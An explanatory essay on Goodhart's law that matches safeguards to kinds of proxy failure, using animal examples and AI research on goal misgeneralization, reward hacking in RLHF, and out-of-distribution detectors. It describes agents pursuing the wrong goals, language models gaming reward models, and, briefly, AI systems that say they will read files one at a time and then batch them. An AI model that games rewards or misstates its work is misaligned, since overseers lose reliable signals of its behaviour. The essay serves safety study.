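# Matching safeguards to the way a proxy goal fails: robustness, mild optimization and adversarial training

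## Proxy goals and three ways they fail

A proxy goal is a measurable quantity that a person, an organisation or a machine pursues in place of something harder to measure. For example, a school's true goal is for its pupils to learn, but it can't measure learning directly, so it sets a test and works to raise the scores, which are the proxy. Optimization pressure is how hard anyone works to raise the scores. It is low if a teacher looks over the results once a year and high if a ministry ties salaries to them. When the pressure is light, the scores are a useful guide to learning, since pupils who know more tend to score higher. But heavy pressure leads teachers to drill old papers and drop whatever the test leaves out, and scores can then rise without any improvement in learning.

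This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noted in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone starts using it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Goodhart's law doesn't explain how a proxy fails. A proxy can fail because the surroundings change, because someone pushes it far outside its ordinary range, or because another party learns to raise it for its own ends. The difference matters for prevention, especially in AI, where developers train systems to maximize scores that stand in for good behaviour. One idea is that each failure needs its own safeguard. On this view, developers would use varied training and detection of unfamiliar inputs for changed surroundings, limits on optimization for extremes, and monitoring and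 adversarial training (training on inputs that someone found by searching for the system's mistakes) for exploitation.

That idea only makes sense if the failures are distinct. Animal behaviour is a good test, because evolved responses are also proxies and biologists have analysed several of them in field studies. An animal's "true goal" here means the effect that led natural selection to preserve the response, such as reaching the sea or feeding its own young.

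### Turtles, gulls and cuckoos

Loggerhead turtles hatch in the sand, mostly at night, and have to find the water. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* reports that under natural conditions they rely mostly on light and head for the brighter horizon above the sea. They also turn away from tall dark shapes such as dunes. These cues point toward the sea on an undeveloped beach, but they often point inland on a beach with hotels and street lamps behind it.

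*Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) shows how often hatchlings lose their way on a stretch of Florida's Gulf coast, using nest surveys from 2018 to 2023. Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests. At 377 of these, or 36%, surveyors found the tracks of at least five disoriented hatchlings, and at those nests a little over half of the hatchlings, on average, had gone astray. About 39% of the strays still reached the water. Others ended up in yards, on roads or in car parks, and hatchlings that wander risk death from exhaustion, dehydration or predators. The survey was observational, so the 36% doesn't isolate the effect of lamps. But McNally and colleagues treat artificial light as the main cause, and their view is supported by the fact that disorientation was more common on nights with less moonlight,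 when a lamp stands out more sharply against the horizon.

Hatchlings follow the same rule as their ancestors and chase brightness no harder, but the beach has changed. Florida's official advice is therefore to change the beach's lighting, using shielded, downward-pointing lamps that give amber or red light, which attracts hatchlings less.

Gulls show a different failure. A gull that finds an egg beside its nest will roll it back in. In the 1950s and 1960s the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends made about two hundred fake eggs, some giant and some square, and set them out in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. With dummies from half to twice the length of a real egg, retrieval rose with size, but there was also a weaker pull towards the normal size, which Baerends's group attributed to fear of the largest models. The gulls also favoured green and liked red least. They clearly preferred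 one densely speckled green dummy, half as large again as a real egg, to the real thing. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, a museum page on the experiment, gives a simpler account, reporting that colour and dots hardly mattered and that the birds would do anything to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners.

Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. The term comes from Baerends's teacher Niko Tinbergen, who found small songbirds so attracted to an oversized polka-dotted dummy that they kept climbing onto it and sliding off.

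*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes a fish that lives in empty snail shells and suggests why selection would leave it a preference with no upper limit. When offered printed replicas with features up to three standard deviations above the average shell, the fish most often showed an open-ended preference for the most exaggerated ones. Such a preference can evolve if the benefit of favouring slightly exaggerated shells outweighs the harm of an occasional absurd choice, and absurd choices hardly ever arise because such shells are so rare. The same reasoning would fit the gull. Its colony and nest were unchanged, and the only new thing was an egg larger than any gull lays. Baerends put the dummy eggs there to study gulls, not to exploit them.

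A female common cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a small bird such as the reed warbler. The cuckoo chick throws out the warblers' own eggs or young, and the warblers then raise only the cuckoo. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, investigated how one chick gets as much food as a whole brood. They first ruled out size as the explanation by putting a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about as big as a cuckoo, into warbler nests. The parents brought it far less food than they bring a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the chick played the calls of a cuckoo or a warbler brood, the parents fed the chick at the rate they would feed a cuckoo. A lone warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a full brood about 3.6 times, and a cuckoo chick 5.6 times.

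A year later the same team refined the explanation in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999). Warbler parents judge hunger by combining the open beaks they see with the calls they hear. The study showed that a cuckoo chick, which has only one beak to open, makes up for its weaker visual signal with sound. The team concluded that the chick succeeds by tuning into the way its hosts weigh signals, not by copying a brood.

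This case differs in having a second optimizer, natural selection on the cuckoos. Cuckoos whose calls brought in more food left more descendants, so over many generations selection favored calls that exploited weaknesses in the warblers' feeding rule. A recent experiment suggests how specific to the host these calls can be. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, and expected the swallows to feed their young more. Males fed them less, and so did females when the calls came from cuckoos that reed warblers had raised. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, but that cannot fully explain the result, since the swallows also fed their young less than they did when the speaker was silent. The calls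 are not tuned exactly to their hosts, though. An earlier experiment that Tian and colleagues cite found that cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, which live an ocean away from the birds that cuckoos usually exploit.

The turtle's surroundings changed, the gull's proxy changed in size, and another animal manipulated the warbler's proxy. A dark beach would fix the turtle's problem, a limit on egg size would fix the gull's, and removing cuckoos would fix the warbler's. The cases overlap, though. At 5.6 calls a second, the cuckoo begs more intensely than any brood, so it also pushes the proxy to an extreme.

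### Sugar

The human taste for sugar combines all three failures, and different papers classify it differently. Sweetness was once a fair proxy for nourishment. *The evolution of personality disorders* attributes the problem to changed surroundings, where the craving for fat and carbohydrates that once led people to game and fruit now leads them to fast food and pastries. *Evolution of the polycrisis* likewise lists overconsumption in sugar-rich environments as an evolutionary trap for individuals. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives chocolate as an example of a supernormal stimulus, which is a failure at an extreme. It adds that producers have fine-tuned their recipes for maximal effect, which is also exploitation.

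These accounts can all apply at once. Someone who can get ripe fruit all year faces only the change in surroundings. Refined sugar adds concentrations that no fruit reaches. A company that tests forty recipes and sells the one people find hardest to stop eating adds an optimizer whose goal is sales. Each problem calls for a different response, and a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, smaller portions don't change the recipe.

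Biologists call a change of surroundings evolutionary mismatch, and the definition of the term helps distinguish that failure from exploitation. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as any deviation in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effects for which selection preserved it, or makes it worse at producing them. A floodlit beach and a street of sweet shops both fit this definition. The reed warbler's nest fits poorly, because warblers have lived alongside cuckoos for a very long time and their surroundings may contain nothing new. The definition also does not require harm. For example, a mouse in a house without cats has no use for its escape responses, but it is better off. A change of circumstances becomes a proxy failure only when following the proxy starts to harm the true goal.

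### Garrabrant's four types

The best-known classification of these failures in AI safety has four types, not three. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out in the essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* and illustrated it with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

- **Regressional.** Selecting on a proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, whom Garrabrant puts at 6′3″.
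- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Garrabrant's example runs the error in reverse: someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- **Extremal.** At extreme values of the proxy the world is different. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed that height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
- **Adversarial.** Using a proxy gives others a reason to game it. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

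Garrabrant then wrote a more formal treatment with David Manheim, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). In their model, a regulator (their word for whoever is optimizing) faces a set of possible states of the world. Each state has a true value *G* and a measured value *M*. The regulator cannot see *G*, so it picks a threshold *c* and allows only states where *M* is at least *c*. Raising *c* increases the optimization pressure.

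In the regressional case, *M* = *G* + noise. Suppose the goal and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, with equal spread. A state that measures 10 then has an expected true value of 5, because on average half of a high reading is noise. The shortfall grows with the reading, but a state that measures 20 still has a higher expected true value than one that measures 10.

Extremal failure lacks that reassurance, and Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In the first, model insufficiency, someone fits a simple rule to ordinary data and leaves out terms that are too small to notice there. Selection then moves to a region where those terms are large. In the second, a change of regime, the relationship between *M* and *G* changes at some boundary *a*, so *G* equals *M* + *x* up to *a* and *M* + *y* above it. For example, if a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design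 limit, anyone who uses it to predict storm damage will underestimate the damage from those winds.

Garrabrant's essay illustrates the turning point with a cloud of points in which proxy and goal rise together, after removing every point outside a large circle around the centre. If we draw a handful of points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy value, it will tend to have a high goal value too. With more draws, both values improve for a while. With an enormous number of draws, the selected point sits at the edge of the circle in the direction of the proxy, where the goal value is back to zero. At that stage, the limit on which points can exist determines the outcome, rather than the correlation.

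Causal failure happens when the regulator acts on the world instead of choosing among states that already exist. A planner who uses wind measurements to site windmills can build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher who alters the grades raises *M* without changing *G*.

In the adversarial case, an agent has its own goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the regulator's measure is *M* = *G* + *X*, where *X* is an irrelevant feature, and the agent favours states where its own goal multiplied by *X* is high. If *X* averages zero, this product is at first no guide to the agent's goal. But then the regulator selects for high *M*, which favours states with large positive *X*. Among those states, a high product usually means that the agent gets what it wants, so the regulator's own selection helps the agent. Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives separately as cobra effects, named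 after the possibly legendary bounty in colonial India that led people to breed cobras for the reward.

Of the three failures, extreme values correspond to Garrabrant's extremal type and exploiters to the adversarial type. Distribution shift, the turtle's problem, has no type of its own. It is closest to the extremal type, which Manheim and Garrabrant liken to what statisticians call out-of-sample prediction, and their change of regime describes a lit beach quite well. But in extremal failure, the optimizer's own selection moves the system out of its familiar range, so optimizing less would bring it back. That wouldn't help on the lit beach, where the surroundings have changed and hatchlings that crawled towards the light half as eagerly could still end up in the car park.

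How we classify the sugar example depends on that distinction. Garrabrant calls it extremal failure because people evolved in places with little sugar and now optimize for it. That explanation involves a change of surroundings as well as an extreme.

The threefold scheme leaves out noise (Garrabrant's regressional type) and mistaken causation (his causal type). Both omissions are partly defensible, because Garrabrant calls regressional failure by far the most benign of his four types, though also the hardest to avoid, and could not think of a good AI example of the causal type. But noise is benign only while very large errors are rare enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens as the error's distribution grows a heavier tail than the goal's, which makes enormous errors more likely than enormous successes. Selecting harder on the proxy first becomes useless and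 then, in the worst case, lowers the expected value of the goal. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) still uses the regressional label, applying it to AI systems that promise to read files one at a time and then read them in a batch, a difference that nine human raters could not reliably detect from the text alone. The paper describes a correlation that breaks at the optimum, which would fit the extremal type about as well.

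### The original remedies

Garrabrant attached a remedy to each type, and this is an early statement of the claim that the safeguard should match the failure.

The advice for regressional failure is to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value, which is still the best bet, and to improve the proxy by finding one more tightly correlated with the goal. Anyone who also needs an unbiased estimate of the result can select with one proxy and check with a second whose errors are independent. Machine-learning engineers do this when they hold back part of their data for testing. For causal failure, Garrabrant suggests choosing among existing options where possible, and otherwise checking that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise the proxy.

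Guarding against extremal failure means choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads somewhere drastically different from where the proxy was learned. Garrabrant names two tools for this, quantilization and regularization. Quantilization picks at random from the good options. Regularization, in machine learning, usually means adding a penalty that keeps a solution simple or close to a starting point.

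Garrabrant writes that adversarial failure is very difficult to avoid in theory and that "we understand very little about how to do this." Keeping the proxy secret may work against ordinary adversaries, as when an employer does not tell staff which figures count, but probably not against a superintelligent one. The other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything else. If the aim is to reach Mars and a planner accepts any complicated scheme that looks likely to work, an adversary can propose one that gets there and also kills everyone. If the planner insists on the fastest possible route, the added steps would slow that plan down and it would lose to a faster one. Garrabrant does not recommend this approach, writing that "it is just all I have."

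That last remedy is the opposite of the one for extremal failure. Garrabrant points out the consequence, which is that the fastest plan for reaching Mars would probably involve accelerations that no human body survives. Someone who mistakes an extremal problem for an adversarial one and follows this list will optimize harder when they should optimize less. This risk is a better argument for matching safeguards to failures than anything in the definitions, though it rests on a remedy that its inventor distrusted.

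All four remedies on the list concern how to choose a proxy or how hard to select on it. They don't help much in a case like the turtle's, where a proxy that used to work fails because the world has changed. The list also omits adversarial training. The pairing of distribution shift with diverse training was added to this scheme later and draws on separate machine-learning research into how models behave on data unlike their training data.

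## Diverse training and detection of unfamiliar inputs against distribution shift

A proxy can match the true goal perfectly throughout training and still fail afterwards, because training doesn't cover every situation. On a dark beach, a sea turtle hatchling that heads for the brightest horizon takes the same path as one that heads for the sea. Natural selection could not favour one over the other, and the difference appeared only when people put up street lamps.

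*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem for machine learning. Training selects one function from a large family according to how well it performs on the training data. If two functions perform equally well there but differ elsewhere, which one the developers get depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers a network starts from. The resulting system sometimes stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and it can happen even if the designers rewarded exactly the right thing.

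The term doesn't cover systems that break. When Shah and colleagues turned one game-playing agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of skill. A skilled system with the wrong goal can do much worse than nothing, whereas a broken one usually achieves very little.

Developers can broadly defend against distribution shift in two ways. They can vary the training conditions until pursuing the wrong goals reduces reward, or they can have the system detect unfamiliar inputs and rely less on its proxy when it encounters them.

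### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on it by reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and gradually repeats the ones that bring reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the team then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

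The agent had learned "go right", which is equivalent to "get the coin" when the coin is always on the right. A success rate alone could easily have hidden this, since an agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins by accident. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% a baseline agent managed. The difference may only reflect better dodging of monsters and lava.

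A program generated the training levels, and the replication used 100,000 of them. The walls and monsters varied from level to level, but the coin was always in the same position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and more randomization helped further.

Their maze experiments suggest that the size of the variation matters too. A simulated mouse that always found its cheese in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. The team then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, putting the coin somewhere completely different in just 2% of levels helped more than one might expect, though the two games differ too much for a direct comparison.

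In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the test offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call that a mistake, because the training data fitted "yellow things" and "lines" equally well and the agent had no other information about which was intended.

Shah and colleagues found that an agent can learn the wrong goal when its training games are too short to vary enough. The agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collected and losing one whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into them. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields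 after the last monster had died, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent, because its training games had included periods without monsters at the end.

Those quiet stretches occurred naturally in longer games, so developers can sometimes get useful variety without knowing in advance which kind they need. The CoinRun fix, however, required someone to realise that the position of the coin was the problem.

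### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a training method that finds the informative levels automatically. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal, and distinguishing if an agent can do perfectly by the proxy but badly by the true goal. For a mouse that likes corners, a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while one with cheese in the middle is usually distinguishing.

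The usual training method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed mixture and tries to maximize the average reward. This goes wrong when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1 and one level in a thousand is distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best possible average, it may well produce this mouse. The team proves more generally that the wrong goal can survive whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average.

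Their alternative is to look at regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward that the agent actually gets:

regret(agent, level) = best possible reward − agent's reward

If the cheese is worth 1 and the mouse goes to an empty corner, its regret is 1. If a wall seals off the cheese, the best possible reward is 0, so the regret is also 0. The method selects mazes with high regret because selecting for low reward could fill the training with impossible mazes, from which the mouse can learn nothing.

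In minimax-regret training, one program picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them to reduce that regret. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is highest on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels keep coming up even if they were rare at the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within some small margin of the ideal minimax solution is also within that margin of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels it might later face. The method resembles adversarial training in that it searches for the agent's failures, but nobody is trying to exploit the agent.

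The experiments used three tasks in small grid mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. The usual levels had three keys to ten chests, so it made sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels reversed these numbers. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training mixture from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents on distinguishing levels only.

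Ordinary randomization kept producing agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every task. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked with less. The most powerful version used each level's exact regret and made small edits to high-regret levels to produce more like them. It worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

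That version relied on a separate algorithm that solved every level to find the best possible reward, which developers won't have outside a toy maze. The realistic version uses the highest score the agent has ever reached in that level as an estimate. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary randomization in the chest task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this happened because a distinguishing level has few chests, so the agent seldom happens to reach a high score there. The estimate then stays too low, the regret looks small, and the program passes over the levels it should choose.

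The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels it finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a designer's reward function is most likely to be wrong in rare corner cases. The method can amplify only the distinguishing levels it can reach, so when the mixture contained none, it succeeded only if the edits could create some.

### Reweighting old data

Developers can't always collect new data, but they may know how the new conditions will differ from the old ones. In that case they can use importance weighting, which counts each old example more or less heavily according to how common its kind will be in future. The weight of an example *x* is

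*w*(*x*) = *P*_new(*x*) / *P*_old(*x*)

Suppose we test a homework helper on 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and it gets 10% of the easy ones wrong and 50% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is 14%. If half the questions in real use will be hard, each easy question gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each hard question a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error rate, 30%, is the correct forecast for real use. In training, developers weight each example's error in the same way, so that each type of question counts in proportion to how often it will come up in real use.

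However, the new figure depends heavily on just ten hard questions. One more mistake on any of them would change it by five percentage points, compared with one point for the original figure. If the test had contained no hard questions, no weighting could have made up for their absence.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies this to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a starting model. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model then trains to get higher scores. As the language model changes, its answers look less like the ones people compared, and the reward model's scores become less accurate.

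Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, without collecting new human judgments. They give more weight to pairs of answers that the current language model is more likely to produce than the starting model was. The weight for answers *a* and *b* is the current model's probability of *a* times its probability of *b*, divided by the same product for the starting model. The method requires knowing how likely the starting model was to write each answer, so it doesn't work with comparisons whose answers come from an unknown source.

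They tested the method on summarization, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. With a one-billion-parameter language model, the share of summaries that beat the reference rose from 62.9% under standard training to 73.6% under the new method. With 6.9 billion parameters, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. The gains on a chatbot task were four points or less.

It's less clear how much of this comes from the weighting. Raw weights for whole texts vary wildly, so the team flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a thousand into 1.007 and a ratio of a billion billion into 1.04. Standard training penalizes the language model for drifting from its starting point, and the team also moved that reference point forward each time they retrained the reward model. In a single-run comparison, moving the reference point alone raised the win rate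 from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without any reweighting.

Ackermann and colleagues describe their problem as distribution shift, which is mathematically correct. But unlike in the turtle's case, the language model's own training causes the shift, and less training would reduce it. That makes it at least as much an extreme-value failure, like the gull's. The same is true of the shifts that the two language-model detectors below face, so their results are weaker evidence about how well detection works when the world changes on its own.

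### Measuring how unfamiliar something is

To detect a shift, a system needs some measure of how far an input lies from what it knows. Plain distance from the average works badly, because it ignores the way features go together. A common alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes both the usual spread of each feature and the correlations between them into account. For an input with features *x*, where familiar inputs have mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, it is

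*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

For example, suppose we describe a chatbot's answers by their length and by how many facts they contain, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. Longer answers usually contain more facts, so let the correlation be 0.6. One answer is two standard deviations longer than average and has correspondingly more facts, at (2, 2). Another is just as long but has unusually few facts, at (2, −2). Both are 2.83 units from the average in a straight line. For two features in these units, the squared Mahalanobis distance works out as

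*D*² = (*x*₁² − 2 × 0.6 × *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − 0.6²)

This gives 3.2/0.64 = 5 for the long, informative answer, which is a bit unusual, and 12.8/0.64 = 20 for the long, empty one, which is very unusual.

If familiar answers follow a bell curve in both features, *D*² follows a chi-squared distribution, and we can calculate how often a familiar answer would be at least this far out. This is about 8% of the time for the first answer and about one time in 22,000 for the second. A system that flags anything below 1% would flag only the second.

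The result in this example depends heavily on which features we chose. If we had measured length and the number of commas, the empty answer might have looked normal.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A distance shows that a situation is new, but not what the designers would have wanted in it. In 2017, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proposed a way to reason about this, called inverse reward design. It treats a reward function only as evidence of what its designer wants, drawn from the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

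Suppose a designer writes a reward function for a robot that crosses fields. The robot should reach a target, prefer paths and avoid grass where it can. None of the training fields contained lava, so the designer never thought about it. A standard robot treats the missing reward for lava as zero. If there is lava on the shortest route, the robot drives through it.

Under inverse reward design, the robot considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write this particular reward function if each of them were correct. A candidate counts as likely if following the written function in the training fields would have led to good results by that candidate's standard:

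*P*(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

Here *β* is how competent we assume the designer to be. The training fields give plenty of evidence about grass, since a designer who valued grass would not have penalized it, but they give none about lava. Candidates in which lava is worth +5, 0 or −100 therefore all remain possible.

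The robot can then plan for the worst of the remaining candidates. If the route through the lava saves two points of travel, its worst outcome is −98, so going round is better. The robot can make this choice without knowing what lava is, as long as it recognises that the written reward is unreliable for lava.

The same caution would make the robot avoid a gold mine if nothing in training involved gold, because candidate goals that penalize gold would be as plausible as those that reward it, and the planner prepares for the worst. The method also needs to recognize lava as something new. If the robot's camera registers it as reddish soil, the uncertainty never arises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a future system could similarly treat the true goal as uncertain, instead of trusting the reward, in the rare levels their own method finds.

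### Two detectors for language models

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use the Mahalanobis distance to detect reward hacking, in which a language model gains reward in ways that don't serve the true goal. Their reward model, InfoRM, condenses each answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. It is trained to keep only the information that predicts human preferences, which is meant to stop it from relying on accidental features such as length.

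The team records where the starting model's answers lie in this condensed space. During reinforcement learning, they measure how far each new answer is from those answers and flag it if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be as far out. The share of flagged answers stays low early in training, then rises sharply as hacking sets in.

To test whether the flags identified hacked answers, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to label answers as hacked if they were badly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. In plots covering four language models and fifteen datasets, the answers labelled as hacked consistently lay far from the rest. Ordinary straight-line distance did not separate the two groups. In the internal features of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers; they did so only in a representation built around human preferences.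 The check covered only the three faults GPT-4 was told to look for.

Miao and colleagues also turn the distance into a penalty. The language model trains on

score − *γ* × *D*

and a *γ* of 0.1 worked best. In one comparison on helpfulness, with GPT-4 as the judge, a language model trained with InfoRM and the penalty beat one trained with a standard reward model 59.8% of the time and lost 10.9% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The reward model accounts for most of that. When the team compared InfoRM with and without the penalty on the same prompts, the version with it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%, which is a small advantage. On prompts about harmful requests, where some hacking had remained, it won 39.2% and lost 16.3%.

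The second detector works after training, when the language model is answering questions. In best-of-*N* selection, a language model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing *N* helps at first and then hurts, because hundreds of answers will include some that the reward model badly overrates. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) reduce the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar.

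They measure unfamiliarity by prediction error. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. It does this well for the kind of answers it has trained on and badly for others, so a large error is a sign of novelty. Game-playing programs have long used the same signal as a bonus for exploring new places, and here it becomes a deduction:

adjusted score = reward score − *λ* × prediction error

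If *λ* is 1, an answer with a reward score of 2.0 and an error of 1.5 ends up at 0.5. It ranks below an answer with a score of 1.4 and an error of 0.3, which ends up at 1.1.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a small language model from Meta on three sets of questions. They trained the novelty detector only on answers to the first set, GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best *N* for each method and then at *N* = 512.

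| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with novelty penalty | Novelty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (other reasoning tasks) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On the word problems, the penalty removes most of the decline. In the other two rows, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking answer. On BigBench-Hard, choosing by reward from 512 answers gave only 1.7% correct, and the penalty recovered only about half of the difference. The penalty compares answers to the same question, so it can't detect when the whole task is beyond the reward model, and in that situation a modest discount is too small.

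Two further results show that detection depends on the detector's design. When the small network learned to predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on the word problems at *N* = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features at the same penalty strength. Larger networks cut the prediction error by about half but were worse at detection, with final accuracy of 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the lighter ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor also predicts unfamiliar answers well, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

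### What to do after a flag

Flagging an unfamiliar input is useful only if the system responds to the flag. Both language-model detectors respond by lowering the flagged answer's score, which suits cases where there are many answers to choose from. If one of 512 answers looks odd, the system loses very little by choosing another.

A second possibility is to stop. Miao and colleagues used the share of flagged answers to decide when to end reinforcement learning with a standard reward model. This worked better than both the same training without early stopping and training with the usual penalty for drift. A deployed system can similarly abstain and hand control to a safe default, if one exists. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car that brakes on a motorway whenever the road looks unusual creates a new danger. A hatchling that froze under a strange sky would still be at risk from predators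 and dehydration.

A system that detects an unfamiliar situation can also ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite 2024 work by Trinh and others in which the agent can accept a penalty to have an expert name the right action. Whether it should ask depends on the stakes. If the penalty is 1 for asking and 50 for a mistake, it should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%, assuming the expert is always right. That assumption is less reliable in stranger situations, which the expert may never have seen either.

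Flagged answers also take up reviewers' attention. If ordinary answers fit the bell curve and the threshold is 1%, a service that produces a million ordinary answers a day will flag about ten thousand of them. Few organisations could have a person check each one, and reviewers who see thousands of false alarms are likely to start approving flagged answers without checking them properly. Flagging only more unusual answers reduces the load but misses more real problems.

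Finally, a system can learn from the new situation. The *CoinRun* replication includes an agent that kept training in the test levels without any information about reward. In one situation, the standard agent ran to the end and stayed there, while this agent turned back and collected the coin. Unlike the standard agent, however, it had the advantage of practising in the new conditions before it was evaluated.

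### What these safeguards miss

Diverse training covers only the variation that someone included or that the training process could generate. Shah and colleagues gave a large language model ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then calculated the result of an expression. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given one with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. All ten examples had included a question, so the model asked one before answering. Asking for help is a learned habit and, like any other, can misfire in new conditions.

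The wrong kind of variety in training data may even make things worse. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as one of the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, because without it an agent just memorises moves and fails harmlessly when the level changes. Training on a hundred thousand CoinRun levels made the agent very good at running to the right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise warn that making skills more robust without correcting the goal could lead to worse outcomes, since the system would pursue the wrong goal more capably. The advice to "train on more diverse data" is therefore too vague to be safe. The data has to include cases where the goal and its proxies diverge, and finding those cases requires either suspecting what the proxies are or having a search method that can identify them.

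Detectors have a different weakness, because they measure how unusual something is rather than whether it is bad. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the novelty penalty moved it down to 996th. But the solution also ignored the required format for the final answer, which is probably what made it look unfamiliar. The penalty would also have lowered the rank of a correct solution in an odd format. The same problem affects any system meant to improve on its training examples, because an answer better than all of them is also unlike any of them.

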